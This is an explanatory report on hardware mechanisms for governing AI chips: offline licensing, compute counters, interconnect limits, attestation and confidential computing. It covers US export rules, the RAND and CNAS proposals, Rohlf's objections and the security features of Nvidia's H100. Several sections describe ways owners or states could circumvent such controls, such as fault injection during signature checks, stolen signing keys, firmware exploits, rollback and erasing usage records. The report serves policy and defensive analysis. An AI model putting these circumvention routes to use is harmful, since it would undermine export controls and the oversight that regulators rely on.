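# Hardware-enabled mechanisms for AI chips: offline licensing, compute counters, interconnect limits and attestation

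## The chip features and rules that the proposals rely on

Hardware-enabled mechanisms are features in AI chips, their firmware or their networking equipment that report or restrict how people use the chips. An AI chip here means a data-centre processor built for training and running AI models, such as Nvidia's H100. Firmware is the low-level software stored on a device that controls its hardware. Researchers have proposed four main kinds of mechanism. Under offline licensing, a chip stops or slows down unless it holds a current signed licence. The licence is a small file that permits a set amount of use and can reach the chip without an internet connection. A compute cap uses a counter in the chip to end or block a training run once the run has used a set amount of computation. An interconnect limit lets a chip exchange data quickly with a fixed group of other chips but only slowly with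 any others. Proofs of computation give an outsider, such as a regulator, a signed statement of what the chips did, while keeping the code and data private.

*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) gives a similar list, with location checks instead of compute caps. The paper also notes that such a mechanism does not necessarily require a new chip, since changing firmware or drivers may be enough if the chip already has the right security features.

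The case for governing AI through chips is that a chip is a physical object that only one party can hold at a time, while data and algorithms are easy to copy and send across a border. The makers are also few. O'Gara and colleagues name Nvidia for design, TSMC of Taiwan for fabrication, and ASML of the Netherlands among the suppliers of manufacturing equipment. They cite an estimate that high-end data-centre AI chips made up less than 0.00025 percent of all chips produced as of 2023, so a rule aimed at them would not affect phones, cars or most other electronics. They also report that developers of the most capable models typically need more than 100,000 H100s. But this approach covers only chips that pass through these firms, and a chip designed and made in China would carry control features only if the Chinese government wanted them.

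### One chip from power-on to first use

All four proposals depend on public-key signatures. The signer generates two linked numbers, a private key that it keeps secret and a public key that it can share with anyone. To sign a file, it computes a short fingerprint of the contents (a hash) and combines this hash with the private key to produce the signature. Anyone with the public key can then check that the holder of the private key signed the file. The check fails if even one character of the file has changed, and the public key does not help anyone forge a signature.

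Before a chip leaves the factory, its maker writes values into one-time-programmable fuses, microscopic elements in the silicon that an electric current can switch from 0 to 1 but no later command can switch back. The fuses typically hold a fingerprint of the maker's public key and a secret unique to that chip. The chip uses this secret to derive its own key pair, called the device key. The maker signs a certificate for the public half of the device key, and this certificate later allows an outside party to tell a genuine chip from a software imitation.

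When the power comes on, the chip runs a short program that the maker fixed in read-only memory. The program loads the first piece of firmware from ordinary storage, checks its signature against the maker's public key, and runs it only if the check succeeds. That firmware checks the next piece in the same way, and so on up the chain, in a procedure called secure boot. The read-only program, the fuses and the keys together make up the root of trust, on which every other security claim of the device depends. A flaw in the read-only program is especially serious because the maker cannot correct it in chips already sold.

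Secure boot verifies who wrote the firmware, but not that the firmware is free of mistakes. A version with a known vulnerability still has a valid signature after the maker releases a fix, so without rollback protection, an owner who wanted to escape a restriction could reinstall it. Rollback protection gives each version a number inside the signed part of the file. The chip keeps a counter that can only rise, often a row of spare fuses burned one at a time, and the boot program rejects any firmware whose number is below the counter. Once the owner installs the fixed version, the chip raises the counter and the old version no longer starts. The counter doesn't rise if the owner never installs the fix, which is one reason several designs tie updates to a licence that expires.

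The chip is now running, and somebody at a distance may want to know in what state. Attestation answers that with a signed report:

1. The verifier sends the chip a fresh random number.
2. The chip signs a message with its device key. The message contains the random number and the fingerprints of the firmware that it loaded at start-up.
3. The verifier checks the maker's certificate, then the signature, then that the random number is the one it sent, which rules out a recording of an earlier answer.
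4. It compares the fingerprints with a list of approved firmware.

Attestation covers a chip's identity and state. A chip with genuine firmware can still train a model that its owner promised not to train, so proving what the chip computed requires additional mechanisms.

Confidential computing builds on attestation. It runs code and processes data inside a protected area, often called a trusted execution environment, that the machine's operator can neither read nor alter. For example, a hospital renting a chip in somebody else's data centre first requests an attestation. If the attestation is valid, the hospital sends its encrypted patient records and a key that only the protected area can use. This is attractive for AI governance because the same arrangement might let a developer prove something about a training run to a regulator without handing over the model.

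*Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), a report from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, notes that the iPhone already uses such features to block unauthorised applications, and that Google uses them to verify remotely that nobody has compromised the chips in its data centres. It finds many of the necessary parts in chips that AMD, Apple, Intel and Nvidia already sell. But it also concedes that firms do not usually design the commercial versions to withstand a well-resourced attacker with physical access to the hardware. The owner of the device wants the protection to work in most commercial uses, but a mechanism that restricts the owner has to withstand tampering by the person who has physical control of the chip and its power supply.

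### Computation and the links between chips

Rules that limit computation usually measure it in FLOP. One FLOP is a single floating-point operation, such as adding or multiplying two numbers with fractional parts. An H100 can perform roughly 10^15 FLOP per second at its peak when it works with 16-bit numbers. A 2023 executive order, since revoked, required developers to report any model trained with more than 10^26 operations. A cluster of 100,000 H100s running at its peak of 10^20 FLOP per second would reach that figure in 10^6 seconds, or just under 12 days. Real training runs fall well short of the peak, and at 40 percent of it the same work takes 29 days.

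Because FLOP are awkward to count directly, some designs count clock cycles instead. A chip's clock is a regular electrical pulse that keeps its circuits in step, with a little under two billion pulses a second in an H100. In one cycle the whole chip can complete more than half a million FLOP, or none if it is waiting for data. A cycle count therefore reliably records how long the chip ran, but gives only an upper limit on the computation it did. The choice of measure affects what a licence or cap can guarantee, because an idle chip uses up a limit set in cycles as fast as a busy one does.

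Chips often wait for data because no single chip can train a large model. Developers split the work over thousands of chips, which must combine their results after each small step before the next can begin. The data travels over two kinds of link. Inside a server, or in newer products inside a rack, chips exchange data over short dedicated connections such as Nvidia's NVLink. Between servers, the data passes through network cards, cables and switches, and each chip usually gets only a fraction of the bandwidth it has over the dedicated connections. Training at the largest scale needs both kinds of link. Much everyday use of a finished model fits inside one server and makes little use of the network, so a limit on the links between servers could in principle hamper large training runs while leaving smaller jobs mostly unaffected.

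### The US export rules

The proposals took their present shape in response to American export controls, which the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the Commerce Department, writes and enforces. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (October 2022) created classification 3A090 for certain high-performance chips and 4A090 for the computers, assemblies and components that contain them. Exporting these items to China now required a licence, and BIS would review applications with a presumption of denial.

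A year later BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) divided 3A090 in two. According to the law firm Baker McKenzie, paragraph .a covers the most powerful data-centre chips and paragraph .b covers less powerful ones that could still train large AI systems; the rule dropped the 2022 criterion based on the speed of a chip's links. It also extended the requirement to more countries and to companies headquartered in China, wherever their machines were, because a Chinese cloud provider could otherwise have trained its models in a data centre abroad.

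CNAS's *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024) reports that, along with this revision, BIS asked the public to propose hardware-based solutions that would limit the training of large models with dangerous capabilities, and that "such items could then be exempted" from the classifications. RAND's 2024 paper, the subject of the next section, responded to this request.

The CNAS working paper explains why an agency might want such help. Exporters and officials have no reliable way to know who holds a chip after it leaves the country. In one reported case, a smuggler set up a shell company in Malaysia, ordered 2,400 AI chips from a reseller, installed them in a local data centre to satisfy inspectors, and then shipped them to China. A shell company costs a few thousand dollars and takes hours or days to create, but investigators may need years to expose it.

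The rules have changed several times since. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which required a licence to export certain chips anywhere in the world. BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, which left exporters unsure which older requirements still applied. On 31 May 2026 BIS clarified that exports to companies with a Chinese parent still needed a licence, wherever those companies were located (Rosenbaum and Levitt, *BIS Publishes Guidance Regarding License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items*, 2026). Sales to China itself had meanwhile become easier. In December 2025 President Trump announced that approved Chinese customers could buy Nvidia's H200 and similar chips, with 25 percent going to the United States (Covington, *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports*, 2026). Since 15 January 2026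 BIS has reviewed applications for certain chips case by case, under strict conditions, instead of presuming denial (Morgan Lewis, *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips Destined for China*, 2026).

The latest change took effect on 19 November 2026. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) formally rescinds the Diffusion Rule and leaves exporters with three main requirements:

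| What triggers the need for an export licence | Main exceptions |
|---|---|
| The chips go to one of about 40 countries that the rules already covered, or to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil | For the five added countries, chips for companies with US headquarters, subject to reporting |
| The chips are for a company whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo, wherever the chips go | None comparable |
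| The chips go to a data centre, anywhere, that gives such companies remote use of more than 12 million units of "total processing performance" | Systems that only recommend products or content |

The figure of about 40 countries comes from Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026). Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) adds the United Arab Emirates to the list of new destinations, with an exception for transactions among preapproved entities. Total processing performance is a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. For an H100 that is about 1,000 times 16, so the threshold corresponds to about 750 chips. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) gives the same conversion, citing TechCrunch.

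BIS's summary of the new rule lists no exemption for chips with built-in restrictions, and enforcement still relies on paperwork. An exporter must find out how the data centre vets its customers and who owns those customers. If the data centre will not or cannot answer, the rule presumes that the exporter knew of the forbidden use, as Holland & Knight point out. A signed count of the computing power each customer received would be much better evidence than a questionnaire, provided the data centre could not falsify it.

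### Who attacks, and on how many chips

How secure a mechanism must be depends on who is trying to get round it. CNAS distinguishes between minimally, covertly and openly adversarial settings. It uses "adversary" for anyone who tries to get round a mechanism, including an ordinary company that wants to avoid a regulation.

An American cloud company that must report large training runs to the US government is a fair example of the minimally adversarial setting. It may be tempted to understate a figure in its reports or delay a firmware update. It is unlikely to open up its chips, because it has lawyers, a reputation to protect and employees who might disclose the tampering. Well-made versions of today's commercial features could plausibly be enough in this setting.

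In a covertly adversarial setting, the chips' owner is willing to cheat but needs to avoid being caught. An example is a data centre operator in a third country who agreed to inspections as a condition of buying chips but secretly wants to serve a forbidden customer. The operator might well tamper with the hardware if nobody could tell afterwards. CNAS proposes tamper-evident chips for such cases, so that any interference leaves a permanent trace that an inspector can find. The mechanism therefore works only if the inspections take place.

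A military laboratory that holds smuggled chips is openly adversarial. It faces no inspections, can destroy chips to learn how they work, and may have the resources of a state. Only tamper-proof hardware, which resists the attack, would help, and that is far harder to build. CNAS estimated in 2024 that leading firms could develop adequate protection in 18 months to four years. It also advised a gradual rollout, with paid attempts to break the features on existing chips before anyone relied on them for exports to China.

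An attack may be of little use if the attacker has to repeat it on every chip. Let F be the cost of discovering an attack and c the cost of carrying it out on one chip. Defeating the mechanism on n chips then costs F + nc. Suppose a technician needs four hours to take a chip out of its server, disturb its power supply at the exact moment of the signature check, and put it back. Attacking 100,000 chips would take 400,000 hours, or about 200 years of full-time work, not counting the chips that break. A smuggler with 64 chips would need less than seven weeks of full-time work. Such physical attacks therefore do less harm to a policy aimed at the largest training runs than to one meant to stop every chip.

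An attack that works on all chips at once reduces c almost to zero. Someone who steals the maker's private signing key can sign firmware with the restriction removed, and every chip that trusts the key will accept it. A firmware bug can have a similar effect, because the first person to find it can publish an exploit for others to download. The maker can fix the bug, but only on chips whose owners install the update.

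Design decisions can move an attack from one category to the other. If every chip contained the same secret, a laboratory that spent a year extracting it from one chip would have defeated them all, so each chip gets its own device key. Even then, an ordinary computer with a single stolen device key can pose as a genuine chip and sign false reports. The verifier can limit the damage by keeping a register of chips, so that a thousand machines using the same identity would stand out.

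## RAND's 2024 analysis and the replies to it

On 18 January 2024 RAND, a non-profit research organisation that does much of its work for the US government, published *Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms*. Gabriel Kulp wrote the 81-page working paper with six co-authors. According to the abstract, as reproduced in Longterm Wiki's *RAND's research on Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms*, they explore the export-control goals such mechanisms could serve, the threats and attacks they would face, and possible protections. The two mechanisms they discuss are offline licensing and the fixed set, an interconnect limit that ties each chip to one group of other chips.

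The paper analyses mechanisms that engineers could build, but it includes no prototype or test against an attacker, so it cannot show how long a mechanism would withstand attack. In 2025, O’Gara and colleagues, including Kulp, called research on licensing for AI chips "nascent" and still listed as an open question how well existing secure boot would protect a licence against tampering.

Two well-known estimates of how soon a mechanism could be ready come from publications other than RAND's. James Petrie's *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Minimal Firmware-Based Design* (2024) suggests that existing chips could support offline licensing within a year if they have certain security features. The CNAS estimate mentioned above is 18 months to four years for adequate protection against tampering. Longterm Wiki also lists kill switches and international AI agreements among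 the RAND paper's themes, but RAND's abstract refers only to US goals, export controls and the two mechanisms.

### An exemption in exchange for a restriction

The paper's subtitle refers to "Technical Solutions to Exempt Items Otherwise Classified" under 3A090 and 4A090, the two export classifications for AI chips and the computers that contain them. A chip maker would build in a mechanism that prevents the uses the government fears, and in exchange the government would stop requiring an export licence for that chip. The maker would gain customers, and the buyer would get a chip it could not otherwise have bought, though with limits on its use.

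Offline licensing lets a government restrict a chip even after it has been smuggled. An ordinary export control has no effect at that point, because the chip works as well for the new owner as for the old one. O'Gara and colleagues give the example of exports to a country where theft or re-export is likely. A diverted chip would run until its licence was used up and then stop or slow down.

The exchange also creates a new risk, since the exemption allows chips to reach buyers who would get few of them under a ban. Suppose, with invented figures, that smugglers would get 10,000 chips past a ban. Under the exemption, every chip carries the mechanism, including the smuggled ones, and the maker sells another 100,000 to buyers the ban would have excluded. If the mechanism fails on all chips with probability p, the expected number of unrestricted chips reaching such buyers is 110,000p, compared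 with 10,000 under the ban. The exemption therefore improves on the ban only if p is below 1/11, which means the mechanism must have more than about a 91 percent chance of holding. A more generous exemption would require a more reliable mechanism.

If the government adds a mechanism to chips that it would have let out anyway, however, a failure only leaves it where it would have been without the mechanism. Even a weak mechanism is then some help, as long as officials do not relax other checks because of it. In *Secure, Governable Chips*, CNAS proposed this as the first stage of a rollout, with firmware updates that would put an early form of licence on chips already due for export to places with a high risk of diversion.

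CNAS also proposed using the exchange as an incentive for research. Its "advance export market commitments" borrow from vaccine policy, where governments have promised to buy a vaccine if a firm develops it. Here the government would promise chip firms access to foreign markets if they develop specified security features. It might agree not to extend controls to more countries, or to relax its presumption of denial for lower-risk customers in China. This would require no public money, and export controls have already cost chip firms enough revenue to make the promise valuable. In a December 2024 working paper, CNAS asked the Commerce Department to define a set of features that would exempt exported hardware from new restrictions.

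A later proposal, rebuilding.tech's *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips*, would leave current controls in place and extend them only to chips that lack a security certificate from BIS and its partner agencies. This is safer for the government than RAND's exchange, because the certified chips were already legal to sell, so no additional chips would become available if the mechanism failed. Chip makers would like it less, since they would have to pay for new security features to keep their existing customers.

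### Licence, meter and throttling

According to O'Gara and colleagues, RAND's analysis divides every licensing scheme into three parts: a licence that sets how much work a chip may do, a meter that measures how much it has done, and throttling when the allowance runs out.

In use, the parts work in sequence:

1. The chip's owner asks a licence provider, which could be a regulator or the manufacturer, for permission to run the chip.
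2. The provider writes a file that names the chip and the allowance, and signs it with a private key.
3. The owner copies the file to the chip. A technician can carry it into the data centre on a memory stick if the machines have no internet connection.
4. The chip checks the signature against a public key in its permanent memory and accepts the allowance.
5. The meter deducts each unit of use. At zero, the chip throttles itself until a new licence arrives.

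RAND lists elapsed time, energy, arithmetic operations and bytes moved among the quantities a meter could track, and O'Gara and colleagues note that modern AI chips already track many of them. Throttling could affect a single function, such as fast transfers to memory, or the whole chip, and could either slow it down or stop it. Secure boot is an extreme case, because a chip without genuine firmware does not start at all.

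Slowing the chip would keep a clerical error at the provider from shutting down, say, a hospital's computer system. But the slowdown has to be steep, because 10,000 chips throttled to 10 percent of their normal speed still have the raw computing power of 1,000 chips at full speed.

The size of the allowance determines how much computation a thief can do before the chips throttle. An H100 running at 40 percent of its peak performs about 4 × 10^14 FLOP per second. With a fresh 90-day licence, it can perform about 3 × 10^21 FLOP, so 10,000 stolen chips could perform 3 × 10^25 in total, nearly a third of the 10^26 operations that once triggered the American reporting rule. Weekly licences would reduce the total to 2.4 × 10^24, but the provider would have to issue 520,000 licences a year for those chips instead of about 40,000, and any interruption in its service would affect the owners within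 days.

An attacker needs to defeat only one of the three parts. A forged licence would give the chip an unlimited allowance, a meter that missed half the work would double the allowance, and bypassing the throttling would make the other two parts irrelevant. O'Gara and colleagues add that cutting the power may help an attacker tamper with the mechanism. For example, if the chip kept its record of past use in ordinary memory, the owner could erase the record by switching the chip off and then load the same licence again. The scheme therefore needs memory that keeps its contents without power and cannot be rewritten by the owner.

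The fixed set needs no licences or renewals, since the maker decides before the sale which chips belong together. But an attacker may be able to join several fixed sets into one large cluster by tampering with only a few chips in each and using them to pass the intermediate results of training between sets. Escaping offline licensing on 10,000 chips, by comparison, requires defeating the mechanism on every chip. O'Gara and colleagues warn that fixed sets could therefore be much cheaper to circumvent than a mechanism that an attacker must break on each device.

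### Who could refuse a licence

Unlike a fixed set, which applies the same limit to every buyer, a licence lets its issuer decide case by case and consider facts that no chip could detect. If investigators discover that a buyer was a shell company, the issuer can decline to issue the next licence. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) calls this discretionary enforcement and points out that requiring a licence for all of a chip's functions is in effect a remote off-switch.

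The same switch would let a government disable a foreign company's chips during an unrelated trade dispute. A country would therefore have good reason to hesitate before building its hospitals or banks around such chips. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* describes several ways to limit this power. For example, the chip could always permit a basic set of safe actions, even without a licence, or several governments could share the right to sign.

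Governments could share control of licensing under either of two rules. The first requires a signature from any one member of the group. In a group of five, an owner would lose the use of its chips only if all five governments refused to sign, so no single government could shut it down. However, one careless or friendly government could license anybody. The second rule requires signatures from a majority, so three refusals out of five would stop the chips, and no government could exempt its own companies by itself.

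Licensing also lets the provider infer how heavily a customer uses its chips. An owner who needs a new licence every nine days is using its chips harder than one who needs a new one every month. The owner does not have to reveal its models or data, though, so the scheme requires less disclosure than a proof of what the chips computed. O'Gara and colleagues raise the broader concern that a regulator who both sees what chips do and controls their use might hinder legitimate business or infringe on personal freedoms.

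### The security module in the CNAS report

The CNAS report, by Onni Aarne, Tim Fist and Caleb Withers, came out ten days before RAND's paper. CNAS published it with another think tank, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (CNAS, 2024). The report's "operating licence" closely resembles RAND's offline licensing, and *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* treats the two as similar mechanisms.

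CNAS sketched an architecture that went beyond licensing. Every high-performance data-centre AI chip would have a hardened security module, a protected component that would block the chip from operating unless its firmware was genuine and up to date. The module would also check for a valid licence where the rules required one. Requiring up-to-date firmware would close the gap that rollback protection leaves when an owner never installs a fix.

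The module would also support attestation, which would let users back up claims about what a chip was doing. CNAS saw the licence mainly as a way to back such claims with enforcement. The issuer could withhold it from an owner that had acquired its chips in breach of an export agreement, or from a user that refused a legally required check. CNAS argued that neither attestation nor licensing needed secret monitoring or a back door, and it wanted to limit the mechanisms mostly to data-centre chips.

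The report gives two time estimates. The range of 18 months to four years covers only the technical work on hardware security. It measures the effort of firms that have committed engineers to that work, so it does not predict a calendar date. CNAS expected developing and deploying the mechanisms as a whole to take months in the most optimistic case and years in the most likely one. The early months would bring only firmware measures like those described above. Tamper-evident hardware would follow, and tamper-proof hardware would come in later generations of chips.

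Both figures are policy researchers' judgements, made without a prototype. CNAS was optimistic because commercial chips already contain some of the necessary parts, and it thought filling the remaining gaps in function would take a moderate amount of work. It named protection against tampering as the main technical challenge. It also acknowledged that, in addition to a working module, governments would need to track who owned each data-centre chip, and inspectors would have to visit in some settings.

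### Rohlf's first objection: one flaw, every chip

In April 2024 the security engineer Chris Rohlf (2024) replied to both reports. He compared the proposals to digital rights management, the locks that publishers put on films and games. In both cases the maker hands over a device and then tries to control how its owner uses it, while the owner can examine it for as long as they like.

Rohlf argued that a mechanism is worth having only if an attacker must repeat the effort of breaking it for every chip. A single programming error in the firmware could remove that protection, because one exploit would then work on all of them.

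He thought such mistakes were likely. Developers usually write the software for protected areas in C, a programming language that requires them to manage memory by hand, and memory errors are a common source of security holes. A state could extract the firmware from a chip and search it for errors. It could also try to steal the source code or break into the computers of the engineers who wrote it.

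Dedicated hardware would be harder to defeat, but Rohlf noted that extra circuits on the chip take up space that could hold more computing cores, and that the maker cannot easily change them later. A separate processor on the circuit board could have seals that detect tampering and could erase its own secrets. He also suggested a physical unclonable function, a circuit that derives each chip's key from tiny accidental differences between chips. An attacker would need special equipment to extract the key. Still, Rohlf expected that a state with many chips to experiment on could usually overcome hardware protections.

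CNAS's proposed security module is a partial answer because it would force owners to install fixes. How much this helps depends on where the flaw is. If the flaw is in firmware outside the module, the maker can release a corrected version, the module blocks the old one, and the attacker loses his advantage when his current licence expires. If it is in the module itself, the attacker may be able to disable the check that forces updates, and would then no longer need to renew his licence or install fixes.

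The module should therefore be as small as possible. O'Gara and colleagues recommend running the checks on a few well-protected components, so that designers have less to defend. They also suggest formal verification, a mathematical proof that a program behaves as its designers specified, for the most critical parts, though they think a complete proof for every component is probably out of reach. If the chip detected tampering, other layers could deactivate it or delete its data. They concede that all of these ideas still need extensive research.

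CNAS had offered the iPhone as evidence that such protection can last. Rohlf agreed that the Secure Enclave, the iPhone's separate security processor, had largely withstood attacks in recent years. He doubted that the example applied to AI chips, because a government would spend far more to escape an export control than anyone spends to unlock a phone. He concluded that a mechanism would have to be "near perfect" to have long-term value.

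That standard suits exports to a hostile state, where RAND's exchange has the greatest potential benefit and the greatest risk. It is too strict for the minimally adversarial setting, where even a flawed mechanism may keep an American cloud company within the rules. CNAS planned its staged rollout around this difference. Rohlf and CNAS therefore disagree mainly about whether a mechanism could ever justify sending restricted chips to China, and less about what one could do in the United States.

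### Rohlf's second objection: chips without the mechanism

Rohlf argued that hardware mechanisms would provide "no protection at all" unless every chip powerful enough to fall under the export controls had one, because an adversary would use the chips without them. He noted that China planned to start at least 18 semiconductor projects in 2024 alone. He wrote that China might be years away from making chips this powerful, but that its spending showed how determined it was to get round the restrictions.

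CNAS would answer that a small number of allied countries control the supply chain for the most advanced chips. If they agreed on a common standard, every new cutting-edge chip could carry the mechanism, and a buyer who wanted a chip without it would have to accept an older or slower one. That buyer would need more chips and more electricity for the same work, so "no protection at all" would then be an exaggeration. This argument becomes weaker as Chinese chips improve, and it doesn't address chips sold before the standard took effect.

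How much those older chips matter depends on the purpose of the policy. If the world's stock of AI computing power doubled every year and all new chips carried a mechanism from a certain date, the older chips would provide only an eighth of the total after three years. They would therefore matter less over time if the aim were to keep a rival from matching the largest training runs of the day. They would remain a problem if the aim were to control every model trained with more than a fixed amount of computation, because 100,000 old H100s could still perform 10^26 FLOP in about a month.

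Delay makes the problem worse under either aim. Assuming the same yearly doubling, a mechanism that arrived after four years (the upper end of the CNAS estimate) would leave almost six times as much unrestricted computing power in the world as one that arrived after 18 months. O'Gara and colleagues also argue, without giving a figure, that the pool of chips without mechanisms keeps growing while the research goes on.

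Their paper came out of an August 2024 workshop of researchers in hardware security, machine learning and policy. Kulp co-wrote it in a personal capacity, and it does not represent RAND's views. It examines four options: verifiable records of training and use, checks on how a cluster is connected, location checks, and offline licensing. O'Gara and colleagues consider designs that need major changes to the chip less promising, because they could take several years to reach production while the pool of chips already sold keeps growing. They see particular value in measures that could also work on those chips.

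Rohlf's two objections are hard to answer together. A firmware update could reach existing chips quickly, but he expects firmware to contain the kind of error that lets an attacker compromise every chip at once. New hardware could force an attacker to work on each chip separately, but it would arrive late and would not cover older chips. A firmware scheme can also be no more secure than the root of trust beneath it, which its designers cannot change in chips that customers already own.

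## What Nvidia's data-centre chips already contain

Proposals for hardware-enabled mechanisms often assume that chips already contain the necessary hardware. Petrie (2024) infers from Nvidia's public documentation, in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using a Firmware-Based Design*, that the H100 has the most important security features for offline licensing. Nvidia's documents can be used to check the assumption component by component for the Hopper generation, which includes the H100, and its successor Blackwell, which includes the B200.

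Nvidia describes many of these parts only in outline. Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2026), in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, tried to fill the gaps by intercepting the exchanges between an H100 and its driver, the software that controls the chip from the server's main processor. They found that Nvidia's documents include diagrams of the chip's security processors but few details of what each one does. A talk at an Nvidia conference and the company's patents give different accounts of which processor handles attestation. Gu and colleagues think this makes no difference to security, since both processors are inside the trusted part of the chip. But a regulator relying on these features would need to know much more about the design than Nvidia has published.

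### Secure boot, rollback protection and key revocation

The H100 checks its firmware in stages. On some versions, including the plug-in H100 NVL, a separate security chip on the same card authenticates the stored firmware before the H100 can start from it (NVIDIA 2024, product brief). A small processor inside the H100 then repeats the check with its own unchangeable boot program. Once running, this processor verifies the firmware of the next processor, which manages the chip's resources. The hardware prevents any change to the loaded firmware until the next reset (Nertney and Mandakolathur 2025, *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs*).

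Gu and colleagues found that Nvidia usually packages the resource manager's firmware with the driver instead of storing it on the card. The driver copies the firmware to the chip at start-up, so Nvidia could deliver a new restriction to existing chips in an ordinary driver update. The chips would check the firmware's signature as they do now.

The owner must then be unable to reinstall the old version. The product brief lists rollback protection as a function of the security chip, but describes the chip checking only firmware stored on the card. A restriction delivered with the driver would need the same protection. NVIDIA's *Secure AI Compatibility Matrix* warns customers who use the security features with Hopper server firmware 1.8.0 or later that rollback to version 1.7.1 or earlier "is not supported". This could mean that the chip rejects the older firmware, as a governance mechanism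 would require, or only that Nvidia will not help a customer who installs it.

The brief also mentions key revocation, which lets the maker withdraw a signing key after a theft. However, a chip can't reject the stolen key until it receives the revocation in an update. An owner who wanted to run the thief's firmware would not install that update, so revocation has the same gap as rollback protection.

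Petrie infers from the brief's mention of rollback protection that Nvidia's chips already have the kind of protected memory that offline licensing needs to record used licences. A chip must store its minimum firmware version in such memory to enforce it. The inference is reasonable, but as Petrie notes, the documentation does not show how much of this memory is free.

Older chips have fewer of these protections. According to NVIDIA, authentication of the start-up firmware began with the Volta generation. The Turing and Ampere generations added encrypted firmware, firmware revocation and countermeasures against fault injection, which includes attacks that disturb the power supply during a signature check. The later Hopper generation was the first to have a root of trust on the chip and a start-up process that records which firmware the chip loaded. An A100, from the Ampere generation, might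 therefore accept a firmware update that adds a licence check but be unable to prove to a regulator that it was running that update.

### The device key and attestation

In addition to its device key, the H100 has an attestation key pair, which it uses to sign its reports. It derives this pair at start-up from its fused secret and the fingerprints of its firmware, so a change to the measured firmware also changes the key pair.

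In normal use, the verifier is a program that belongs to a customer who rents the chip and wants to check it before sending data. Gu and colleagues traced most of the procedure on an H100. The random number in step 3 is a standard part of SPDM, the industry protocol that the chip and driver use to communicate securely.

1. The verifier collects a chain of five certificates. The chip supplies the ones for its attestation key and device key, and the driver supplies three others that lead up to Nvidia's root certificate.
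2. The verifier replaces the root certificate with its own trusted copy, in case someone has tampered with the driver. It then checks each signature in the chain and asks an Nvidia server whether the company has revoked any of the certificates.
3. The verifier requests a report and includes a fresh random number.
4. The chip returns a signed report with 64 records. Each contains the fingerprint of a measured component, such as a piece of firmware or a configuration setting. The report also identifies the versions of the driver and the stored firmware.
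5. The verifier checks the report's signature and downloads Nvidia's reference values for those versions. These files have their own signatures and certificates, which it checks as well.
6. It compares the fingerprints with the reference values. If any differ, the chip fails. If they all match, the customer can switch the chip into a ready state and begin work.

If a data centre sent a regulator such a report from each of its 1,000 H100s every morning, the regulator would learn that 1,000 genuine chips had started with approved firmware and settings. It would not learn what the chips had computed, for whom, or whether the data centre had other chips it never reported. The reports would also not show where the chips were, since a chip can send the same answer from any country. Firmware can change at a reset, so a morning report does not guarantee which version runs in the afternoon.

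Attestation also has no effect on a chip whose owner does not use it. If Nvidia revokes a chip's certificate, customers who check will refuse to send it their data, but the owner can still run it in ordinary mode. Nertney and Mandakolathur explain that in confidential mode, programs can run only after attestation has succeeded. The H100 can therefore already block work until a check is complete, but the customer's own software lifts the block. Offline licensing would need a similar block that only a regulator's signature could lift and that the owner could not avoid by changing modes.

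The procedure also depends heavily on Nvidia, which issues the certificates, runs the revocation service and publishes the reference values. If Nvidia approved firmware with a security flaw, a chip running it would still pass. A regulator could run its own verifier and require newer firmware, but it would need Nvidia's help to judge which versions were safe.

### Confidential computing

The customer's program runs in a protected virtual machine, a software-defined computer that shares a physical server with others. Nertney and Mandakolathur state that this protection requires both Nvidia's chip and an Intel or AMD main processor that can isolate the virtual machine from the server's operator. A flaw in the main processor could therefore expose the customer's work even if Nvidia's chip had no flaws.

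When the operator turns on confidential mode, the AI chip blocks outside access to most of its memory and settings. It also disables its debugging port and limits the server's remote-management controller to reading basic information about the card's health.

Gu and colleagues tested part of this barrier. They wrote a program that tried, as a hostile operator might, to read the H100's control registers, the small memory locations that hold its settings. The program made about 4.2 million reads each in ordinary and confidential mode. In ordinary mode, 7.94 percent returned a value other than zero, compared with 0.02 percent, or 1,042 locations, in confidential mode. The barrier blocks most access, but Nvidia has not published what the remaining locations do, so outsiders cannot tell whether they matter.

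This protection does not restrict what the customer computes. A company could train a forbidden model inside the protected area, and neither the operator nor the regulator could see it. Confidential computing is useful for governance only when combined with a way to reveal selected facts about the hidden work, which a later section covers.

Nvidia also assumes a weaker attacker than some of the proposals do. Nertney and Mandakolathur include "basic physical attacks" in the threat model, such as attaching a device that records traffic between the AI chip and the main processor, but exclude sophisticated physical attacks and denial of service. Gu and colleagues give the example of opening the chip's package to read the memory inside, where the data are not encrypted. They note that this is difficult and would probably destroy the chip. A military laboratory with smuggled chips might still try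 it, though a cloud company is unlikely to do so on a customer's behalf.

Denial of service matters more for a reporting scheme than for a licence. An owner who cuts the power to a licensed chip only stops himself from using it, but an owner who has to send reports could stop them and blame a technical fault. The rules would need to treat a missing report as a violation, or at least as grounds for an inspection.

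Confidential mode is also available on chips that Nvidia made for China. Nvidia's *Trusted Computing Solutions Release Notes* list the firmware needed for this mode on the H20 and H800, two reduced versions of its Hopper chips. An export scheme that relied on attestation might therefore not need a new chip for the Chinese market.

### Encryption between chips

An AI chip exchanges data with the server's main processor over PCIe, a standard connection inside computers. In confidential mode, Hopper and Blackwell chips encrypt this traffic with a 256-bit key that the driver and the chip agree on at start-up. Each message also carries an authentication tag, so the receiver can detect any alteration. Both sides count the messages and use the count in the encryption, so a recorded message fails the check if someone resends it.

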